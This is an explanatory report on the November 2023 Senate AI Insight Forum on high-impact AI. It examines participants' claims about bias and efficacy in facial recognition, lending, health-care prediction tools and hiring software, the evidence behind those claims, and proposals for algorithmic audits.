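# The Senate AI Insight Forum on High-Impact AI and Civil Rights, November 1, 2023

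## What was the forum, and who was in the room?

The Senate AI Insight Forum on high-impact AI was a closed two-hour meeting in Washington on November 1, 2023. Sixteen guests talked with US senators and their staff about artificial intelligence in finance, health care, housing, employment and criminal justice. It was the fourth of nine forums that Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, held between September and December that year. His co-hosts were Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico. The forum had no formal definition of "high-impact AI", but in practice the term covered any system whose output can seriously affect a person's rights, safety or liberty, or their access to credit, housing, care or work.

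The Senate normally gathers evidence in committee hearings, which are usually public. Witnesses testify, senators question them in short turns, and a transcript follows. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by Tech Policy Press, reported that Schumer considered this "traditional approach of committee hearings" inadequate. He wanted the forums to "supercharge" the committees' work by building consensus before anyone drafted a bill. The forums were less open than hearings. More than sixty-five senators came to the first one in September, but they could not ask questions and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who objected.

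The public record of the fourth forum consists of Schumer's opening and closing remarks and the participants' written statements, which Schumer's office published. The statements are prepared texts, not sworn testimony or a transcript. Accounts of the discussion itself come from what some participants told reporters afterwards.

### The session and its guests

Axios reported that the forum ran from 3 to 5 pm, after a morning session on AI and the workforce. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* (2023), Schumer split the time into an hour on risks, which he led with Young, and an hour on opportunities, led by Rounds and Heinrich. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023) reported that the audience was mostly staff because senators had to vote that day on amendments to a spending package. Jason Oxman, one of the speakers, estimated that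 about ten senators besides the four hosts came at some point.

| Type of organisation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Companies that build or use AI | Dave Girouard, Upstart (online lending); Hoan Ton-That, Clearview AI (facial recognition); Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models); Prem Natarajan, Capital One (banking); Reggie Townsend, SAS Institute (analytics software); Seth Hain, Epic (health records software); Tulsee Doshi, Google |
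| Trade association | Jason Oxman, Information Technology Industry Council |
| Auditing consultancy | Cathy O'Neil, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) |
| Universities | Arvind Narayanan, Princeton; Surya Mattu, Digital Witness Lab at Princeton; Julia Stoyanovich, New York University |
| Civil rights and policy groups | Lisa Rice, National Fair Housing Alliance; Yvette Badu-Nimako, National Urban League; Dominique Harrison, Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies |
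| Union | Janelle Jones, Service Employees International Union |

Miller called the panel "somewhat balanced" and counted fourteen people: seven from industry, three from academia, two from civil society and two consultants. Those figures match the guest list if they leave out the trade association and the union and include Harrison as a consultant, which is how Miller describes her later in the article. If Oxman is grouped with the companies he represents, industry had eight of the sixteen seats. The sources differ on Harrison's affiliation. Miller's list has her directing technology policy at the Joint Center, a think tank on Black communities, while the text of the same article and Axios both place her at the AI Equity Lab that the Brookings Institution was about to open.

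### The law that the discussion assumed

Most of the discussion of bias assumed familiarity with three federal statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bars discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes, and adds disability and having children in the household to Title VII's list. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars discrimination in lending, and adds marital status, age and income from public assistance to Title VII's list. It also requires lenders to send an adverse action notice, explaining why, to anyone they refuse credit or offer worse terms.

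Discrimination under these laws comes in two forms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a landlord turns away Black applicants or a programmer enters race into a scoring formula. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or model disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company had required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that employees without either were already doing well, and the requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. The doctrine had a weaker legal basis in credit, where in 2023 it rested on the regulation that implements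 the statute and the Supreme Court had never ruled on it.

The doctrine matters for AI because a model can discriminate without ever seeing race or sex. Take an invented case. An employer's screening model favours applicants with short commutes, since they tend to stay longer in the job. In a segregated city, 60 of every 100 white applicants pass the screen and 30 of every 100 Black applicants do. Commuting distance is here a proxy variable, a data point that stands in for race because the two are correlated, so deleting race from the data changes nothing. The Black pass rate is half the white one, well under the four-fifths that federal hiring guidelines use as a rough warning line. The employer would then have to show that commuting distance is job-related and a business necessity. Even if it could, a rejected applicant might still win by pointing to another screen that works as well with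 a smaller gap, if the employer refuses to adopt it. (Had the employer picked commuting distance *because* it tracks race, that would be disparate treatment.)

None of the three statutes governs a police officer who runs a suspect's photograph through a face search. People arrested by mistake generally have to sue afterward under the Constitution.

### Schumer's remarks and the guests' complaints

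Schumer opened by focusing on the "real pain" that systems already in use were causing, rather than on "doomsday scenarios". The examples were loan decisions by algorithms trained on biased data, medical tools built on data from patients who do not resemble the population, and facial recognition, which Schumer said had been "proven" to have considerable bias by skin tone and gender. Before any guest had spoken, Schumer also said that everyone agreed on the need for federal guardrails.

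Two hours later, Schumer (2023) concluded in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* that unchecked bias does real harm, especially to marginalised communities, that AI can also empower those communities "if done right", and that the federal government must help create guardrails. The opening text had already made that last point, so the closing text is poor evidence that the discussion changed anyone's mind. Stoyanovich told Tech Policy Press that President Biden's executive order on AI, then two days old, hardly came up.

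Several guests thought the forum was far too short. Two hours split among sixteen people is seven and a half minutes each, even if the senators say nothing. Harrison told Miller that there "just wasn't enough time" to raise her hand again about bank algorithms at the forum, where representatives of financial institutions had dwelt on the benefits. When asked what else the forum should have covered, Mitchell wrote "EVERYTHING" and singled out consent and the measurement of data. Mattu also wanted more on consent and pointed out that the United States has no comprehensive privacy law.

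The guests said less about whether the forums were balanced. Stoyanovich was unhappy with the first forum, where about sixty per cent of attendees were public figures from high-profile technology companies, and was glad that later ones had "more diverse voices". Outside critics were angrier, mostly about one guest.

### Clearview AI at the forum

Clearview AI sells what it calls a search engine for faces. Hamilton (2026) describes how it works in *In re Clearview AI*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. The company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and its software turns each face into a "facial vector" that records its geometry. When a customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, the system returns pictures it identifies as the same face, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics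 or religion. Clearview's customers once included private companies, but since a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), if not earlier, it has served only government agencies and their contractors.

In his written statement, *AI Insight Forum*, Ton-That (2023) argued that Clearview is a limited tool that police use after a crime, never in real time, and that searches only public images. He cited accuracy tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, and a form on which officers must enter a case number and a reason before each search. Most of the statement is a list of successes. The FBI used Clearview to identify people who stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Ukrainian agencies used it to identify Russian soldiers and the dead. A Homeland Security operation identified 311 missing and exploited children in three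 weeks. A Florida public defender used it to find a witness, and prosecutors dropped a manslaughter charge that could have meant fifteen years in prison. These are serious benefits, and regulation that ignored them would be bad. But the seller chose these examples, and the statement gives no figure for searches that found nothing or pointed to the wrong person.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that leads a coalition for a ban on facial recognition surveillance, wanted Clearview excluded from the forum. Its director, Evan Greer, said in a statement that the invitation was "like inviting an arsonist to a meeting about fire safety" (Fight for the Future, 2023). On this view, no safeguard can help because collecting faces without permission is itself the violation, and Congress should outlaw such companies. Schumer did not answer the Washington Examiner's questions about why Clearview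 was there.

Inside, Ton-That spoke about Ukraine and child predators, and several people present told Miller that he got a notable share of the speaking time. They attributed this partly to the loose format and partly to how much of the session concerned facial recognition. A labour leader, whom Miller does not name, replied that the same tools had been used to surveil workers and unmask protesters. (Jones was the only union representative on the guest list.) That objection doesn't depend on the tools being inaccurate, since a perfectly accurate search would make it easier to unmask protesters.

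### Senator Markey's letter

On November 20 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, took up Ton-That's offer to be "part of the conversation" and sent him eleven questions, with answers due on December 11. Markey (2023) cites at least six false arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches. One of those arrested was a Detroit woman who was eight months pregnant and had contractions in the holding cell. In New Orleans, police had run fifteen searches in a year, fourteen of them on Black suspects. Six searches returned a match, and three of those matches were wrong. All 129 of Detroit's searches in 2020 were of Black people.

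This is thin evidence against Clearview in particular, because, as Markey concedes, neither New Orleans nor Detroit used its system. Six matches, three of them wrong, are also too few to give an error rate, and the Detroit figure shows whom police searched for, not how often the software was wrong. The letter ties Clearview itself to one false arrest, in which a Louisiana sheriff's office relied on its results to get a warrant for a Black man from Georgia who had never been to Louisiana. The letter also says that police in Indiana had obtained warrants on Clearview results alone, and that the company's old marketing had invited officers to "run wild" with searches.

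Markey's fourth question weakens Ton-That's case the most. He asked whether anyone independent had tested the system under the conditions of police work, where the picture may be a blurred still from a shop camera and the officer may have no training. NIST's tests do not reproduce those conditions.

Clearview does not seem to have published an answer to the eleven questions. It had answered earlier letters from Markey in writing, first in Clearview AI (2020) and two months later through a lawyer in Ekeland (2020). Both replies are on the senator's website. This time Ton-That sent a comment to the trade publication Biometric Update, which published it in *Biometrics match the innocent, US Congress asks questions*. He wrote that the company complied with the law, that customers had run more than a million searches, and that "one false arrest is one too many". He added that a match is only "the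 beginning of the investigation". An error rate can't be calculated from the million searches because nobody has published how many of them sent police after the wrong person.

### What has happened since

The number of known false arrests has risen from Markey's six to fourteen, according to *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, which Yu and Wessler wrote for the ACLU. Nine of the fourteen took place before Markey wrote, so his count missed at least three, which confirms his remark that the true number was "surely higher". The other five date from August 2024 to August 2025.

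Their account of how the arrests came about weakens Ton-That's defence. Police often did not treat the match as a starting point. In at least seven cases they put the matched face in a photo line-up and the witness picked it, which is unsurprising because the software had chosen that face for its resemblance to the culprit. In others, an officer compared two pictures by eye and did no further checks. Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

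The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But better algorithms will not remove this problem, partly because the databases are so large. Clearview's held more than 60 billion images by early 2026, according to a federal contract described in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. If a system confused two strangers once in every hundred million comparisons (an invented rate), one search of that database would still return about 600 wrong pictures. If the database has no picture of the culprit, every result will show someone else who looks similar.

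At least two of the fourteen cases involve Clearview. In the first, Randal Quran Reid, the Georgia man in Markey's letter, spent six days in jail. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the Louisiana sheriff's office later agreed to pay him $200,000. In the second, Clearview's software linked Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, to a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent more than five months in custody until prosecutors dismissed the charges in December 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. Fargo's police first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later, on March 24, 2026, their chief apologised and announced new limits on the technology, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

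Ton-That stepped down as Clearview's chief executive in December 2024, and shareholders voted him off the board in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI removes founder from board*. His successors turned to federal contracts. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $9.2 million deal for investigations of child sexual exploitation and of assaults on officers, according to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*. Customs and Border Protection signed a $225,000 contract in February 2026. Markey and three colleagues have introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban both agencies from using facial recognition and make them delete the data they hold, FedScoop reports. Clearview is also testing a tool that uses a matched face to find the person's possible addresses, employers, associates and social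 media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*.

The lawsuits have cost Clearview less than one would expect from the headlines. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, fined it £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned the fine the next year, finding that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025, a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on three of four grounds (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview appealed to the Court of Appeal, where a three-day hearing opened on October 19, 2026 (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

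In the United States, Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it had agreed to settle a class action on behalf of everyone in its database by giving them the value of a 23% stake in the company. The appeals court in Chicago rejected the settlement on July 13, 2026. Hamilton objected to how it divided the money. Each class member would get ten shares in Illinois, which has a strict biometric privacy law, five in California, New York and Virginia, and one everywhere else, but nobody representing the one-share group had agreed to this. Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or letting the business continue as before. A separate California case is due before a jury on March 1, 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

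## What harms did participants describe, and how good was the evidence?

Most of the written statements were about software that estimates something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan, fall ill or do a job well, although Clearview got most of the attention. Narayanan (2023), in *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI*, calls this software predictive AI and notes that much of it is simple regression, a century-old technique that has little in common with ChatGPT.

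Participants complained that some of these systems treat some groups worse than others, and that some don't work for anyone. These complaints are easy to confuse, but a tool can have either problem without the other. For example, a lender that approved applicants by lottery would pass most bias tests, even though a lottery can't identify who is likely to repay.

### Mortgages, redlining and advertising

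Rice (2023), in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice*, traces today's biased data to the 1930s. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a New Deal agency, drew colour-coded maps of neighbourhoods and marked some in red as "hazardous", partly because people of colour lived there. It based the ratings on the opinions of local real estate professionals. On Rice's account, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) then used the maps to decide which mortgages to insure. Mainstream lenders still cluster in white areas, and expensive lenders in communities of colour. Borrowers who pay more are more likely to fall behind, and their missed payments then enter the data used to train credit-scoring and tenant-screening models.

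Historians dispute part of this. Fishback and colleagues (2022) found that the FHA was already avoiding Black neighbourhoods before the maps existed. But Rice's argument depends only on the exclusion having happened, not on which agency began it.

In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Harrison (2023), a consultant and co-chair of the Brookings lab, adds a concern about people with little or no credit history. Lenders increasingly judge them on alternative data, meaning information not usually in a credit report. This can get people loans they would otherwise be refused, but the new variables may correlate more strongly with race or sex than the old ones did. Harrison has the same worry about software that values homes. She describes these as risks and does not estimate their size.

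Rice writes that Black and Latino borrowers pay $765 million a year too much because of "discriminatory automated mortgage pricing systems". Her source is a 2019 draft of a paper by four economists. The paper's method relies on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, handle the risk of default. They take on that risk and charge for it according to a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid therefore pose the same credit risk to the lender, which should have no risk-based reason to charge one of them more.

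The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), still finds that Black and Latino borrowers pay significantly higher rates, but puts the cost at "over $450 million" a year. It had been out for almost two years when Rice wrote. Her use of the word "automated" is a bigger mistake, because the estimate covers all kinds of lenders, including those who deal with borrowers face to face. In the draft, the rate gap was about 40% smaller at online "fintech" lenders than at face-to-face ones. In the published version, the two kinds of lender had similar gaps on Fannie and Freddie loans, and fintech lenders had smaller gaps on some FHA loans.

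Even the lower figure is contested. An American borrower can usually pay "discount points" up front in return for a lower rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one borrower pays $2,000 at signing and gets 6%, while another pays nothing and gets 6.25%. Anyone who compares only the rates will think the lender overcharged the second borrower. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, used data on rates, points and fees. They too found racial gaps in rates, but differences in points offset them, and lenders offered minority and white borrowers the same combinations of rates and points. *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, warns that this choice between fees and rates can make some methods of detecting discrimination give false results. Some of the $450 million may therefore be interest that borrowers paid because they had less cash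 at signing. That would fit the history of unequal wealth that Rice described, but it would not be discriminatory pricing by a lender or its software.

The evidence on housing advertisements is firmer, though participants barely use it in their statements. Harrison writes that platforms let advertisers target users by race and sex, and Rice mentions her organisation's suit against Facebook, which ended in a 2019 settlement. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent, alleging that its algorithms used protected characteristics to help decide who saw housing advertisements, even when the advertiser had chosen a wider audience. Meta settled the same day, so no court ruled on the claim. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and dropped a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers. It also built a system to make the audience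 that saw an advertisement more closely match the audience eligible to see it. By the end of 2023 the difference between the two audiences by estimated race had to be no more than 10% for 81% of housing advertisements.

### Upstart's case for AI lending

Dave Girouard, Upstart's chief executive, gave the most specific evidence that AI can widen access to credit. He reported that the company's model approves 43% more Black borrowers than "a credit score only model", at annual rates 24% lower (for example, 19% instead of 25%) (Girouard 2023, *Written Statement of Dave Girouard*). He added that about half of Americans have credit scores good enough for bank-quality credit, while more than 80% have never defaulted.

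The result depends heavily on the comparison model. Lenders commonly look at more than a credit score, and Upstart's annual studies use a stronger comparison model that does too. In Upstart's *2022 Access to Credit Report*, that model has six inputs, including the applicant's debts relative to income and the size of the loan. Upstart's model approved 35% more Black applicants than it did. A year later, Upstart announced that it had overestimated how well the comparison model performed, and corrected the figure to 91%. Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* uses a comparison model with seven inputs and gives a figure of 52%. Upstart's model approved more Black applicants in all these comparisons, but the size of the increase isn't a stable measure, since correcting the comparison model changed it from 35% to 91%.

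Even with a 43% increase in approvals, Black applicants could be approved far less often than white applicants. Suppose a credit-score model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 28 of every 100 Black applicants, and a better model approves 70 and 40. Black approvals have risen by 43%, but the Black approval rate is only 57% of the white rate, up from 56%.

An independent monitor did find a gap. In early 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, calculated that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, about $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Senators then questioned Upstart and five other companies about their use of educational data, according to a review published by Senator Warren's office. That December Upstart signed an agreement, published by the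 NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model for adverse impact on protected groups and look for fairer alternatives that predicted equally well.

In its second report, in November 2021, Relman Colfax found "statistically and practically significant" approval disparities for Black applicants compared with white ones. The firm had not adjusted for creditworthiness. It said the gap did not by itself show a violation but did oblige Upstart to look for a less discriminatory model. By September 2022 Relman Colfax had identified one that would probably have been viable, but Upstart had updated its model before the firm finished the analysis.

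Relman Colfax, the monitor, and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may give up. Nobody knows exactly how well a lending model will perform on future borrowers, so Relman Colfax wanted to accept an alternative if its expected performance fell within that range of uncertainty. Upstart objected that this would sacrifice too much accuracy and proposed its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate its claimed benefits. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) says the monitor found no pricing disparities and no variables acting as close proxies for race. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund had cautioned earlier that such tests can't rule out proxies formed by several variables together. The monitor did find lower approval rates for Black applicants, a gap Upstart called "an industry-wide challenge driven by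 decades of racial inequities", as National Mortgage News reported.

Girouard told the senators that "bias can be avoided" and that third parties validated Upstart's testing data. He did not mention the approval gap that the monitor had reported two years earlier. He could fairly have cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversaw Upstart's early tests and reported in 2019 that they showed no disparities needing further analysis. But the tests the bureau described compared Upstart's model with a traditional one, so a model could pass them and still show the gap the monitor found between Black and white applicants.

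In *AI Insight Forum Remarks*, Natarajan (2023) writes that Capital One, which has more than 100 million customers, has "established fair lending and data privacy governance processes" and shares its approach with regulators. That may well be true, but he gives no approval rates by race or bias test results, so an outsider can't check it. Upstart's record looks worse than Capital One's partly because Upstart allowed someone to examine it.

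### Health care

The statements' best-documented case of racial bias involves a tool sold by Optum, a health services company. Hospitals used it to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. Narayanan takes the case from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The tool predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, and the hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for extra help.

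Cost was a poor measure of need. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Selecting by illness instead would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 18% to 47%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mix of health and cost, which removed 84% of the bias.

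Optum replied, correctly, that its tool predicted costs accurately. The mistake was choosing to predict costs, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would have missed the bias. Rice mentions the reverse error, medical formulas that explicitly include race. One such formula rated Black patients' kidneys as healthier than those of white patients with the same blood test result, which could delay a place on the transplant list. American kidney specialists replaced the formula in 2021.

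The other complaint was that some tools don't work. Epic's sepsis model, for example, was meant to warn staff which hospital patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan writes that Epic claimed an accuracy of 76–83%, that hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool, and that an independent test then measured 63%, "barely better than the flip of a coin".

According to a footnote, these percentages are AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. This is different from the share of patients the model gets right. For example, suppose two of ten patients develop sepsis and the model scores them 9 and 3, while the other eight score 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 and 7. The patient with sepsis scores higher in twelve of the sixteen possible pairs of a patient with sepsis and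 one without, so the AUC is 75%. That figure doesn't depend on when the alarm sounds, but the model is right about eight patients if it sounds at scores of 6 or more and only five if it sounds at 4 or more. A model that never sounded the alarm would also be right about eight patients, but it would miss both cases of sepsis.

The 63% comes from Wong and colleagues (2021), who checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Calculated from their counts, the model's accuracy was about 80%, lower than the 93% it would have achieved by always predicting "no sepsis". The phrase "63% accuracy" is therefore misleading, but the results still support Narayanan's low opinion of the tool.

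Epic objected that the Michigan team had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. In 2022 it released an overhauled version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, tested the old version on data from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, when a warning is most useful. It ranked patients no better than chance. Some of its apparent skill had come from signs that staff were already treating the patient. Neither Michigan study measured how well the new version works.

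Hain (2023), in *AI Insight Forum Written Statement for Seth Hain*, does not mention the sepsis model. He writes that Epic's customers use more than a thousand AI models, and he credits one at Stanford, which warns when patients are about to deteriorate, with helping to cut such events by 20%. An independent study by Gallo and colleagues (2024) also supports a benefit. It compared Stanford patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, and found that emergencies and transfers to intensive care were about 10 percentage points less common above it, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 20 points. Stanford had also changed how nurses and doctors responded to alerts, so the result reflects the model and the new response together. Still, this predictive tool seems to have helped patients, and Narayanan's statement includes no similar example.

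Writing for the National Urban League in *AI Insight Forum: High Impact AI*, Badu-Nimako (2023) hopes that models could use health records to identify pregnant women at high risk of complications, since federal data suggest that 60% of maternal deaths are preventable and Black and Indigenous women die more often. She also warns that algorithms could lead to wrong decisions about how much care Black patients get. The Optum case shows why both the hope and the warning are reasonable. A maternal-risk model trained on past spending or diagnoses could overlook the women it was meant to find.

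### Hiring and work

Employers use software to rank résumés, score video interviews and infer personality. Harrison concedes that there is little research on discrimination by these tools, because developers keep their methods secret and personnel files are confidential. Stoyanovich's more basic complaint, in *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), is that some of the tools give arbitrary answers. She writes that a hiring tool may rate an applicant's fit for a job differently depending on whether the résumé is a PDF or raw text.

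Stoyanovich's source is an audit she carried out with Rhea and colleagues (2022) of two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which claim to read an applicant's personality from a résumé or online profile. The team submitted the same applicants' material in different forms. Crystal often gave different personality scores for the PDF and plain text of the same résumé, and a score that changes with the file type isn't measuring personality. Humantic AI linked applicants to outside profiles, often the wrong ones. But the audit did not test whether anyone lost a job, and results from two products can't support her wider statement that "many employee selection tools" are inconsistent and arbitrary.

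Narayanan went further and wrote that there did not appear to be any peer-reviewed validation of *any* automated hiring tool. Outsiders had audited two leading products for bias, but the terms of those audits excluded whether the products worked. His claim was out of date by 2024, when Liff and colleagues, several of them employees of the vendor HireVue, published a validation of automated interview scoring in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. Across five organisations, the scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of performance at work, so they accounted for about 6% of the differences in measured job performance. This evidence comes from the seller and the correlation is weak, though human interviewers also find job performance hard to predict.

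Language models have since made it much cheaper to screen applicants, and the evidence of bias has become harder to summarise. An and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than otherwise similar men and Black men lower than otherwise similar white men, enough to change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details to the task, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to be selective. Models that had seemed unbiased in simpler tests then favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, but the size and even the direction of the bias can probably still depend on the instructions, so finding no bias with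 one employer's prompt is weak evidence that there will be none with another's.

The evidence that automation can help is also better now. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment firm in the Philippines that randomly assigned some 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI voice interviewer or a human one. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. This supports using AI to gather information about applicants, but it isn't evidence that software can judge character from a résumé.

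The union's complaint is about what happens after hiring. In a letter signed by Janelle Jones, the Service Employees International Union (2023) argues that employers use electronic monitoring and automated management to watch workers, suppress union activity, push workloads "to the point of injury" and discriminate against women and people of color. (Schumer's office filed the letter under the name of another union official, Alvin Velazquez, and nothing in its text indicates which of that day's two forums it was for.) None of the letter's seven footnotes supports these grave charges. They cite a policy framework, newspaper articles about the power of large technology companies and a report on their lobbying. The union represents more than two million people, many of them care workers, janitors and security guards, and could have described what had happened to some of them.

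## How did participants propose to audit AI and hold its users to account?

Most participants wanted AI systems tested more thoroughly, though they differed over what the tests should measure and who should run them. Such a test is usually called an algorithmic audit, a structured check of whether a deployed system works, for whom it fails and whether it treats groups differently.

### O'Neil's method

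*Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023) gave the most detailed account of how to run an audit. O'Neil, a mathematician who founded the consultancy ORCAA in 2016, begins her audits by asking, "For whom could this fail?"

She answers it with a method she calls an Ethical Matrix. The auditor first defines a use case, which specifies who uses the system, on whom, where, and to make what decision. The auditor then asks each affected group how the system could help or fail them, and finally measures those concerns and ranks them by urgency. With a sepsis alarm, for example, patients might worry about missed cases, nurses about false alarms and managers about cost. Epic's AUC figure doesn't directly measure any of these, whereas the Michigan team's counts of missed cases and false alarms measure the first two. The weak point is the second step, because people can't raise concerns about a system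 they have never heard of, and the patients whom Optum's tool passed over probably didn't know it existed.

The next stage, Explainable Fairness, turns a concern into a plain statement that data can confirm or refute. O’Neil's hypothetical example is a student lender whose average interest rates differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after accounting for borrowers' FICO credit scores. These invented figures show how the test works:

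| | 100 white borrowers | 100 Black borrowers | Gap in average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credit scores | 80 borrowers, 6.0% | 40 borrowers, 6.5% | 0.5 points |
| Low credit scores | 20 borrowers, 10.0% | 60 borrowers, 10.5% | 0.5 points |
| Everyone | 6.8% | 8.9% | 2.1 points |

The lender fails the audit if the auditor compares all borrowers, but passes easily if the auditor compares only those with similar scores. Lenders have a reason to prefer the second comparison, since people with low scores default more often. But if the scores reflect past discrimination, as Rice argued, comparing only borrowers with similar scores hides some of that discrimination's effects.

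A lender could also keep adding factors until it passed the audit. Suppose the gap within each score band were 1.4 points, and the lender persuaded the auditor to account for the borrower's college as well. If most of the gap lay between colleges, it might shrink to 0.4 points without the lender changing anyone's rate. College can be a proxy for race, which was the complaint about Upstart and Howard University. The one-point limit is also a choice, and on a $30,000 loan repaid over ten years, a borrower charged 7% instead of 6% pays about $1,800 more.

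O'Neil leaves these choices to regulators, companies and data scientists working together. Her method can't determine what they should account for, but it makes a company state its choice in words that a borrower could understand and dispute.

A system that passes an audit before launch can still fail later, for instance because different people start applying. O'Neil therefore wants continuous monitoring, which she compares to an aircraft cockpit. Each serious way the system could fail gets a gauge, with a limit that should prompt someone to act. The auditor tests the system before launch and also helps design the gauges. This is sensible engineering, but it means the auditor is partly judging its own work, usually for a paying client. O'Neil did not ask Congress to require any of this, but showed how it fits the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST. Frazier and O'Neil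 (2026) later discussed where audits risk creating a false sense of security, on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*.

### Testing whether a tool works at all

Narayanan complained that auditors had focused on discrimination and neglected performance. The most important of his five recommendations was to set standards for efficacy. Outside auditors would keep testing products after release, because he considered companies' internal audits insufficient. The government would consider minimum performance requirements for the most consequential decisions. He suggested that NIST lead the work on auditing methods, which he admitted were immature.

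One of his examples shows why the tests have to continue once a tool is in use. Toronto used AI to predict when a public beach would be safe for swimming. The water was unsafe on most of the days when the city declared it safe. The tool was not meant to be used alone, but officials never questioned its recommendations.

A minimum performance standard is hard to set. Narayanan writes that tools for predicting reoffending have an AUC of around 70%, and that a formula using only age and the number of prior arrests does as well. A minimum AUC of 65% would allow those tools, while a rule that a product must beat the simple formula would exclude them. Neither rule compares the tool with an unaided judge, who might do worse than both the tool and the formula. Narayanan left such details to each sector.

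His other recommendations are less contentious. Agencies should publish inventories of the automated systems they use. A 2020 executive order had told federal agencies to do this, with poor results. People should get explanations and a practical chance to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Government buyers should demand transparency and impact assessments from vendors, with help from a central pool of experts. He expected this to raise standards for private customers too. His fifth recommendation is to do all this through existing regulators.

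Some of the technology companies' representatives wanted similar things. Townsend (2023), of SAS, asked for government standards that include bias detection, auditable decisions and monitoring, since models tend to get worse with age. He also recommended model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's training data, intended use and performance. SAS sells software for monitoring models, so it would probably gain from such rules. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who helped invent model cards, wanted measurement to start earlier, with the data. She told Miller that developers use "whatever is available" and fix problems afterwards. In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) later told a Senate subcommittee that the industry's practice had gaps in areas including rigorous measurement of data and models, foresight, due diligence and transparency.

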